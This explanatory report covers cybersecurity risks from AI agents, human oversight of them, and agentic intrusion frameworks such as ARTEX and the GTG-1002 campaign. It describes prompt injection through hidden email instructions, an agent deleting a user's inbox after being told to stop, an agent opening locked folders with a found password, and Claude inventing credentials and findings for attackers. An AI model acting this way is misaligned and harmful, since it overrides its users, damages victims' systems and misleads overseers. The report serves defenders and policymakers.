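# Cybersecurity risks from AI agents acting without human oversight, and how governments weigh them against other AI harms

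## What an AI agent is and how closely people supervise it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, that plans and takes actions in a loop towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent sends emails, edits files or runs programs itself, whereas a chatbot leaves the person to act on its answer. An agent can take hundreds of these steps without anyone watching.

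The cybersecurity risks of agents come from that difference. A person can direct an agent to break into a network, an outsider can take over someone else's agent, and an agent can go beyond what its user asked for. Governments also have to deal with harms from what AI models generate, such as fake sexual images or disinformation, and they have limited staff and money to address both kinds of harm.

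Agents that change things, rather than just look up information, have quickly become common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, tools for taking actions (such as editing files, sending email, or moving money) rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures measure what people install and only indirectly what their agents do.

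### The loop, on an ordinary office task

Suppose a clerk in a firm's accounts department asks an AI agent to send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days overdue. The software around the model, often called the harness, passes this goal to the model along with descriptions of the tools it can use to search the ledger, search the mailbox and send emails.

The model has no direct contact with the ledger. It produces only text, some of which takes the form of tool calls. A tool call follows a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its settings, in this case a ledger search for invoices older than 30 days. The harness runs the search and adds the result, say 14 invoices, to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the next call, a search of the mailbox for recent letters from the first customer. In those letters, the customer disputes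 the bill. The model's next step might be to skip the customer, draft a softer letter, or send the standard reminder anyway. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message without a tool call, or until a limit on time or cost ends the run.

Unlike older automation, an agent can act without a rule for each situation, and nobody wrote one for disputed invoices. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that an observer could mostly list in advance what a trading bot or a scheduled script might do. That isn't possible for an agent, because it chooses its tools and intermediate steps as it goes. Each action is also less directly tied to what the clerk intended, since she asked for reminders and never thought about the dispute.

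Most agents have two kinds of memory, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes alongside the loop. Short-term memory is the text of the current task. Long-term memory is a store outside the model that the agent can search in later sessions. It could hold a note that one customer wants letters by post, for example. If somebody puts a false note in that store, it can cause trouble months later.

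Larger jobs often involve sub-agents. A coordinating agent splits the work and hands the pieces to other agents, perhaps one for each sales region, while the clerk still sees one conversation on her screen. Some systems create sub-agents without a person's request, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries.

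An agent also needs privileges, which are permissions to read, change or run something on a system. The reminder task requires permission only to read the ledger, search one mailbox and send mail from one address. Connecting the agent through the clerk's own login is easier than setting up exactly those privileges, but that login may also give access to the personnel folder and allow changes to customers' bank details. The damage a mistake can do then depends almost entirely on the login rather than the task. A chatbot that invents a fact misinforms somebody, but *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same error in an agent can lead to an altered file or a money transfer that nobody can reverse.

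An agent keeps its privileges even when a user tells it in plain words to be careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts the case of a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. It could do this because her instruction was text for the model to take into account, and the mail system's settings still allowed it to delete messages.

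### The vocabulary of a break-in

Discussions of agents often use a few terms from network security. To illustrate them, suppose an intruder wants the same firm's payroll records.

The intruder first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The firm's web server might have one. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it or has had no time to issue a fix, because defenders have had zero days to repair it. Zero-days are valuable because even a firm that installs every update promptly is vulnerable to them.

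The web server probably holds no payroll data, but it may hold a credential, meaning a password, key or digital token that proves identity to a system. With a stolen credential, the intruder can log in to a second machine, find more credentials there, and continue to the payroll server. Moving between machines inside a network in this way is called lateral movement, and it can look like normal staff activity to the firm's monitoring software.

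A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching anything outside it. Security researchers open suspicious files in sandboxes to contain any damage, and developers run agents in them for the same reason. A sandbox is much weaker if it has a route to the internet or contains a real credential.

Most of this list applies to an agent working in a firm. It holds credentials and reads material from outside the firm, and unsupervised software can try to log in to a neighbouring machine as easily as a person can.

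### Three routes to harm

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, by what route, with what access, and to whom. Most threats from agents on computer networks follow one of three routes.

| Route | Who intends the harm | What access the agent has | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed misuse: a person uses an agent to attack others | The person running the agent | No rightful access to the victim's systems, only what it gains by breaking in | The model's developer, by blocking requests or closing the account; the victim's own defenders |
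| Hijacked agent: an outsider causes somebody else's agent to act against its owner's interests | The outsider, usually without the owner's knowledge | The privileges that the owner granted | The owner, by granting less or holding risky actions for approval; the agent's developer, by filtering what the agent reads |
| Unsanctioned action: the agent acts outside its scope, and no person asked for it | Nobody | The privileges that the user granted, plus anything else within reach | The person supervising the agent; whoever set up its sandbox and its limits |

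In the accounts department, directed misuse would be a criminal using an agent to probe the firm's web server. A hijack could start with a customer's email containing a hidden instruction to forward the ledger to an outside address. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The firm's agent would take an unsanctioned action if it hit a locked folder while looking for a missing invoice and opened the folder with an administrator's password it had found in an old email.

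Stein uses nearly the same categories: the misuse of agents for attacks, security flaws in agents and their tools, and changes agents make that their users did not intend. Stein adds a fourth group, structural risks, in which many agents acting at once cause damage that none would cause alone, for instance by emptying bank accounts at the same time. Stein writes that structural risks are still mostly theoretical.

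In directed misuse, the user is the attacker, so the user's supervision of the agent protects nobody else (see the last column of the table). If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone can run it without the developer's controls, only the victim's defences remain. Surveys of how carefully users watch their agents are therefore relevant to hijacked agents and unsanctioned actions, but almost irrelevant to directed misuse.

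National-security risks here are threats to the networks and services that a state depends on, such as its power supply, hospitals, military systems and government records, when the damage could exceed what a single firm or police force can handle. Content-related harms come from what an AI system generates, such as sexual images of real people, disinformation, biased output or dangerous advice. They reach their victims through people who see, believe or act on that material.

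### Four ways to supervise an agent

Human oversight means a person's ability to see, approve, stop or reverse what an agent does. Products offer several forms of oversight, which differ mainly in when the person gets involved.

When an agent needs approval before each action, the harness pauses at every tool call, shows it to the user, and waits for a yes or a no. For the 14 overdue invoices, that means one ledger search, 14 mailbox searches and up to 14 emails, for a total of up to 29 approval prompts. The clerk can refuse any action before it happens, but reading that many prompts may defeat the purpose of using an agent.

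Requiring approval only for selected actions reduces the number of requests a person must review. For example, an agent may run searches on its own but need approval to send an email. The protection then depends on the rule that selects the actions. If the rule overlooks a dangerous kind of action, every action of that kind goes ahead without approval. The user or the vendor may write the rule, or a second AI model may judge each action as it comes up.

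In live monitoring, the agent runs freely while a person watches its output and interrupts when something looks wrong. The person can interrupt only after the agent has taken at least one action. If the agent is sending the wrong letter, the clerk can stop the run after two customers and spare the other twelve, but she can't prevent a single command from wiping a folder.

The last form of supervision is reviewing logs after the agent has acted. If a log was kept, reviewers can establish what happened, and they can sometimes repair the damage if the action is reversible. For example, they can restore deleted files from a backup, but they can't take back an email the agent has sent.

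People combine these kinds of supervision, and they also prepare before the agent starts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their respondents set limits in advance, followed some runs live and checked results at the end. How closely they looked depended on trust, the importance of the task, the likely consequences and time pressure. Unlike the other methods, limits set in advance work when nobody is there to supervise.

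### What people do in practice

The largest body of usage data comes from a vendor, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Anthropic's Claude models, some through Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and some through the interface other firms use to build their own agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

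Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's stop. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent as it works. That is plausible, though the reasons people give for stepping in suggest that they watch more for bad work than for danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation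 to Action Approval* and found much the same. Of these developers, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other firms build on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where Anthropic's staff found none. Involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for zero-days.

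*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It graded how much autonomy each product allows on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 to 5, and two of the five browser agents gave the user no easy way to steer once a task was under way. Agents on business platforms were at low levels while staff designed them, but at levels 3 to 5 once they were running, when a new email or a changed record triggered them with no person present.

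Five of the 30 agents offered a way to watch critical actions live. Ten showed detailed traces of what the agent did. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products. Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some products may have controls that their developers have not described publicly.

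Newer figures suggest that manual approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most prompts concern harmless commands, so the company commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

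An automated classifier that judges each tool call blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, in place of asking the user. The experiment calls for some caution because Anthropic used it in a product announcement, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they would have lost nothing if a disk were wiped. People guarding their own files may do better, though probably not six times better. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that the check is better than having users constantly click to approve commands, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous ones.

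Yan found a much higher catch rate among people outside the software industry. In this simulation, 113 participants supervised an agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request. Two features of the simulation probably account for much of the difference. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, with the amount or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so attentive participants soon had a reason to stay attentive. In real work, the bad action may be one in thousands and may look like a line of code.

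In Yan's study, users who wrote standing rules, an obvious remedy for fatigue, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excess than people who were asked to approve each action. The rules covered spending, sending, deleting and private data, but users chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests.

Bad approval prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

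Knowing about the dangers of agents does not appear to make developers supervise them more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, against 43% among the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without reading them. Among developers who read the agent's code with care, 61% often approved actions without a close look, against 67% of the others, a gap well within chance. These figures are self-reported by volunteers. Nearly everyone in these studies apart from Yan's participants writes software, so how closely other workers, such as accounts clerks,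 supervise their agents is largely unmeasured.

### How much review a firm can afford

The arithmetic of review explains part of this behaviour. Take an invented firm with 200 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour. Together they take 12,000 actions an hour. If a careful look takes 30 seconds, reviewing everything takes 6,000 minutes of work in every hour, or 100 full-time reviewers:

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × seconds per review × share reviewed ÷ 3,600

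If the firm reviews 2% of actions, the load falls to 240 an hour, which two reviewers can handle only by working without a break. Any burst of activity would create a queue, so a sensible firm would hire a third. The firm would also need fewer reviewers if they worked faster. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, the firm would need about 27 people to review every action, but the participants missed two-fifths of the excess.

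Whether reviewing 2% of an agent's actions is safe depends on which actions are reviewed. If the 2% is chosen at random and ten harmful actions occur in an hour, there is about an 82% chance that reviewers see none of them (0.98 to the tenth power). The reviewed share has to include every action that nobody can undo and every action that widens the agent's reach: payments, deletions without a backup, messages to outsiders, any use of a credential the agent did not start with, changes to privileges, code from outside the firm, and attempts to connect beyond the sandbox. Reviewers also have to see each of these actions before it runs, because a log entry cannot stop a payment that has already been made.

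If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, they would all fit, taking up 96 of the 240 places and leaving 144 for the rest. But the share is probably higher in other kinds of work, because about half the tool calls in that sample were software work, where most steps are edits that a programmer can roll back. In the invoice task, 14 of 29 actions are emails to customers. For work like that, the firm would have to approve actions in bundles, with the clerk checking the list of recipients and the text of the letter once. People may even be better at judging bundles than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of single actions, although some of the rejected plans must reflect a preference for a different design.

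In practice, software will have to pick out the 2%. If it finds 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did, and reviewers stop 59.6% of those they see, as Yan's participants did, then reviewers will see about nine of every ten dangerous actions and stop about five. If they caught only as many as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about one. These rates come from unrelated experiments, so the result isn't a forecast for any real firm, but it shows that choosing the right 2% solves only part of the problem. Reviewers also need prompts they can understand, few enough of them to stay alert, and a view of the steps that led up to each action. Zhang and colleagues warn that a series of actions can do damage even when each one looks harmless, such as opening the payroll file, compressing it, and attaching it to a draft.

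A few of the 240 review slots should go to actions picked at random from those the selector let pass, since otherwise nobody learns what it misses. Checking 24 an hour gives 192 in a working day, which is enough to notice an error that affects one action in a hundred but far too few for one in ten thousand. The remaining 98% must be actions where the firm can tolerate mistakes, inside a sandbox or on files with backups, with a log complete enough to reverse them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 of 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

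## Attackers who use agents to break into networks

An agentic offensive framework is software that coordinates AI agents to carry out several stages of a network intrusion. Most frameworks that attackers now have are free tools for penetration testing, in which a firm hires specialists to break into its systems and report what they find. These tools work equally well for breaking into systems without the owner's permission. In 2025 the best-documented group of attackers had to build its own framework, but by the autumn of 2026 criminals and state-backed groups could download one.

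### How a framework divides the work

A person names a target and an objective. In ARTEX, the framework that has drawn the most attention, a planning agent then splits the objective into smaller tasks for worker agents, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The workers run security tools, use a language model to interpret the results, and report back. The planning agent decides what to try next.

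Suppose the operator wants the payroll records of the firm whose clerk was chasing invoices. One worker might list the firm's internet-facing systems while others look at its web server and a login page for suppliers. If the web server is fully updated, the planning agent drops it and puts more workers on the supplier page. If a worker finds a password, the planning agent creates tasks for whatever that password opens. The operator can run the same job against 50 other firms at once without reading any of the output until a worker reports success.

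ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI's list of compatible models includes Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese models. If one developer refuses to serve the operator, the operator can switch to another developer's model.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

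Anthropic gave the first detailed account of an attack that used an AI agent to break into networks in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days it closed the group's accounts as it found them, and it notified the authorities and affected organisations.

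Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, compared with 5 to 20 minutes for the person. If the person's shortest times correspond to Claude's shortest, and the longest to the longest, people supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time in these two examples.

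These percentages measure shares of the work, and a person can control an operation while doing very little of the work. GTG-1002's operators let their agents carry out routine steps but held the important ones for approval, much as a careful firm might. "Largely autonomous" fairly describes the scouting and the sorting of stolen data, but it describes the campaign as a whole poorly, because people decided to move from scouting to breaking in, and from breaking in to stealing data.

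The operators had reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as important as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new, since they relied on free tools that defenders already know how to detect. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when the models frustrate everyone else. Tentler misread the number, which measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often it complied. Still,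 it's reasonable to wonder why attackers would get so much more from a model than professional testers were getting at the time.

A more damaging complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file names, that investigators normally publish so that other defenders can look for the same intruder. Anthropic also did not answer requests for technical information from BleepingComputer, a security news site. Nobody outside the company could therefore check the number of targets, the link to China or the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a story about how capable its model is, but it was also the only party with the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do.

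Anthropic later conceded part of Beaumont's point. It compared GTG-1002 with other misuse of Claude and found that the group had used about as many techniques as attackers the company rates as medium risk. Anthropic still gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 because of how the group had used an agent to link the techniques.

A low success rate, which also led Ars Technica to question the use of all this automation, matters less when each attempt takes little effort. In a later campaign, agents targeted about 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or 4.5%. A human team with time for only 20 targets would have to break into 45% of them to do as well.

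### What Google saw by May 2026

Google runs AI models and investigates break-ins for clients through its subsidiary Mandiant, so it sees some attacks from both the attacker's and the victim's side. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes a group with suspected links to China that used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike recorded its findings and used them to choose its next tool, while Strix checked suspected vulnerabilities. Google concluded that such tools could help attackers search more widely for weaknesses with minimal human oversight. The report describes scouting and checking for vulnerabilities but does not report any theft.

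The same investigators found criminals preparing to use a zero-day in a popular administration tool against many victims at once. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. People planned the operation and AI supplied a tool for it, so the case is evidence of what models can find but provides little evidence about agents acting alone.

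According to Google, attackers mostly use language models for the same things as everyone else, which are research and troubleshooting.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI dates the first attacks with it to August at the latest. On 13 November the bureau warned that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could use the framework to attack several organisations at once. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* collects the main cases:

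| Attack | Targets | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised | Microsoft, which blamed the China-aligned group Storm-0940; the security firm Huntress, which counted the victims |
| South Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed | FBI |
| South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven arrests | South Korean police |
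| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised | The security firm CrowdStrike |

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers, and the intruders reached the customers through its cloud backup service. According to some news reports, the FBI said the intruders gained access to all 2,250 environments. Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* instead reports that the bureau referred to "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. In that case, Huntress's figure of 162 victims would be about 7% of the attempts, which is still a lot for a break-in at one supplier.

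The figures for Vapor Panda conflict too. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, but the table lists nine organisations. The larger count may refer to individual systems, or it may include failed attempts. Nine is the safer figure, and the 4.5% above is based on it.

None of these totals shows how much of the work the agents did. The intruder at the South Korean banks ran ARTEX together with Claude Code agents, and the gang used ARTEX for most but not all of its thefts. CrowdStrike reports in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that the spies connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and one other commercial model. Calling these cases "AI attacks" as if they were all one kind of event is therefore misleading. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, also warn against treating ARTEX activity as a single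 campaign, since many unrelated operators use the framework.

McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security firm Wiz, linked one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator's agents tried many ways to break in, and most of the attempts they describe were crude and easy to notice. But at one victim, the agents started with stolen credentials, copied private code, collected more credentials and eventually gained administrator control of a group of servers.

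Wiz had linked nine incidents to the trend by the end of October. Over the next three weeks, companies disclosed another 20, and requests to Wiz for emergency help tripled. Some of that increase is probably due to better recognition. ARTEX agents often label their work with words such as "pentest", so investigators who know the signs can now identify attacks that would have gone unattributed in August. Wiz also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against these attacks. Its account is not fully independent of Google's, since it describes Google's threat researchers as internal partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has no such commercial interest, reported on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk, a government technology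 news site, pointed out that CISA gave no number.

Google's investigators also found intruders using another framework, Cairn, against aerospace targets in the United States. Another actor scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October with a platform built on PentAGI, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Attackers would therefore still have alternatives if only ARTEX were removed.

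### Thefts that paid for more thefts

Running hundreds of agents costs money, because developers charge for all the text their models read and write. A customer's software gets access to a model with an API key, a digital token that identifies the account to bill. An attacker who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense.

Amazon found attackers using agents to break into networks on a large scale. Its MadPot network consists of decoy systems, some of which imitate services for reaching AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November, ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests that included their working memory, with their instructions, plans and claimed results. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes Amazon's findings. In the largest campaign, agents searched for poorly protected AI applications, took the API keys stored in them,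 checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model use needed in the next round of searches.

The operators set rules for the agents in advance. The agents had to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live systems to hobby projects, and grade every key by what it gave access to. Some instructions excluded government websites and targets in mainland China. The agents could follow these rules without approval for each theft, so their operators had less to do than GTG-1002's, but people still decided which kinds of targets to attack or avoid.

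Amazon cautioned that it could not verify every outcome in these records and that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target listed. The records come from the agents themselves, and GTG-1002's agent reported successes it hadn't achieved, so the captured instructions are probably more reliable than the captured results. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, time-zone settings, tools and choice of targets.

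Google's investigators saw the same kind of theft from the victims' side. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges for model use passed $100,000 in a day in some 2026 cases, and in the worst ones reached $1 million before the victim stopped them. It also reports that thieves resell the access through underground shops for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill. A developer that notices the abuse can revoke the key, but this cuts off a paying customer, and the attacker moves on to the next key in the pool.

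### How much the word "autonomous" covers

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, begins with the definition "Agentic means autonomous, or independent". This definition is too loose to distinguish one attack from another. An operator who approves each major step has a different role from one who writes rules and then leaves the software to run, but either may call the software autonomous.

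The strongest example of attackers using an agent without human oversight is exploit_agent, a framework that Google described in November 2026. Google's investigators found it on a server that the operator had left exposed to the internet. When the maker of a popular web application announced a security update, the framework compared the old code with the new, looked for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google wrote that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop "for the first time". The server also held data stolen from victims, so the attackers had done more than experiment.

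People still built the system and connected it to its models. The victims were mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggested to Google that the operator preferred such targets. The system automated the steps from the announcement of an update to the launch of an attack. Google's account doesn't establish that the agents also chose which stolen data to keep or what to do with it. The account also rests on one server and one company's interpretation of it, though the physical evidence is better than anything Anthropic published about GTG-1002.

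Google uses the word "autonomous" in two ways. On 16 November it announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post that promotes its own defensive products. In its full threat report, published the same day, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Both statements can be true if the first refers to simple attacks on known flaws. A reader who saw only the short post would think that Google had already observed the sophisticated attacks it was predicting.

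Unreliable output still limits what attackers can leave to agents. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by language models, and none of them worked. Defenders still lost time because somebody had to test each one.

### What developers lose when the model is open-weight

Anthropic's entire response to GTG-1002, from noticing the requests to closing the accounts, depended on Claude running on computers the company controlled. Anthropic also improved its cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests or outputs judged to aid an attack.

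Once somebody runs a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no account to close and no requests to examine, and it can't recall the copy. The model may have been trained to refuse harmful tasks, but anyone who has its parameters can retrain it to comply.

Attackers already prefer models of this kind. When the FBI analysed ARTEX systems under attackers' control, it found that they most often used Chinese models, especially the Flash models from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' parameters. The bureau attributed this to the models' capability, low cost, and "lack of observable guardrails" when the user describes the job as penetration testing. Some of these attackers probably rent the model from an online service, which could cut them off, but they could then switch to another host or to their own hardware. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to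 both leading commercial models and models running locally.

Safeguards on closed models are still useful under these conditions because they can push attackers towards weaker models. The amount of protection depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which capability tests measure only roughly.

ARTEX is just as hard to withdraw. Its author took the original down on 8 October after the reports of abuse and denied any part in the attacks. By then other programmers had made hundreds of modified copies, known as forks, and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO is also circulating. In November, attackers were using a fork called AntiFox to search for Amazon cloud credentials, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

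Open-weight models also make it harder for the public to learn about attacks. When an attacker runs a model on their own machine, its developer can't see the activity and so can't publish a report like the one on GTG-1002. Investigators then depend on victims, decoys and attackers' mistakes. Mistakes have helped them so far, because ARTEX's control panel was open to the internet by default, and researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed panels by early November. Operators who secure their panels are harder to study, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers.

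### Why the official advice is ordinary security, done faster

CISA's alert of 30 November states that the frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks do increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried against each one. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed.

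If the techniques are the same, the same defences apply. CISA told organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, install important updates first, require a login method that a fake website can't capture, give each account only the privileges it needs, and divide networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything. Security agencies have given this advice for years, and most of it works however fast the attacker moves. For example, a barrier between the web server and the payroll system can stop an intruder even when no one is on duty.

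A security update shows attackers where the old flaw was, and a system like exploit_agent can act on that information straight away, so delaying the update is risky. Language models are better at exploiting these flaws than at finding zero-days, according to Google, because they have little material to search: two versions of the code, the release notes and any published research. Monthly updates may have been safe enough when a skilled person needed several weeks to write an exploit. An FBI official told a conference in September that the pace of discovery was already forcing organisations to update more often, CyberScoop reported.

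The claim that only speed and scale have changed may not hold for much longer. The number of zero-days under attack rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. One month isn't enough to establish a trend, and the count alone doesn't show that AI found the flaws. If the rise continues, prompt updating will protect firms less, since no update exists for a zero-day, and they will have to rely more on limiting privileges and dividing their networks.

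Scale also means that more organisations need the advice. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and other organisations faced only routine scanning. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that agents remove this protection, because they can study even a small firm's forgotten website or home-made software. His argument fits the FBI's observation that ARTEX was particularly good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old internal tools. Roth recommends switching off whatever people don't need.

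Attackers currently give up stealth for speed, and defenders can use that. CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity and keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre suggests setting up decoys, since fast and methodical agents are likely to run into them, as they did with Amazon's decoys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects attackers to adapt and wants defenders to keep changing their decoys.

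Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds in time. The security firm Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline still takes an hour. CISA recommends deciding in advance who may contain an attack and having those people practise. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further. It counts approval chains that require a human signature among the hardest gaps to close, and wants management to settle which decisions defensive agents may make themselves.

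John Harmon, an Elastic vice president and former analyst at the US National Security Agency, would let agents sort alerts and begin responding but keep people in charge of critical decisions. Elastic sells security software, but his distinction is reasonable because defensive agents, like any others, need approval for irreversible actions. An agent can isolate a laptop without asking, but a person should approve disconnecting a hospital's records system.

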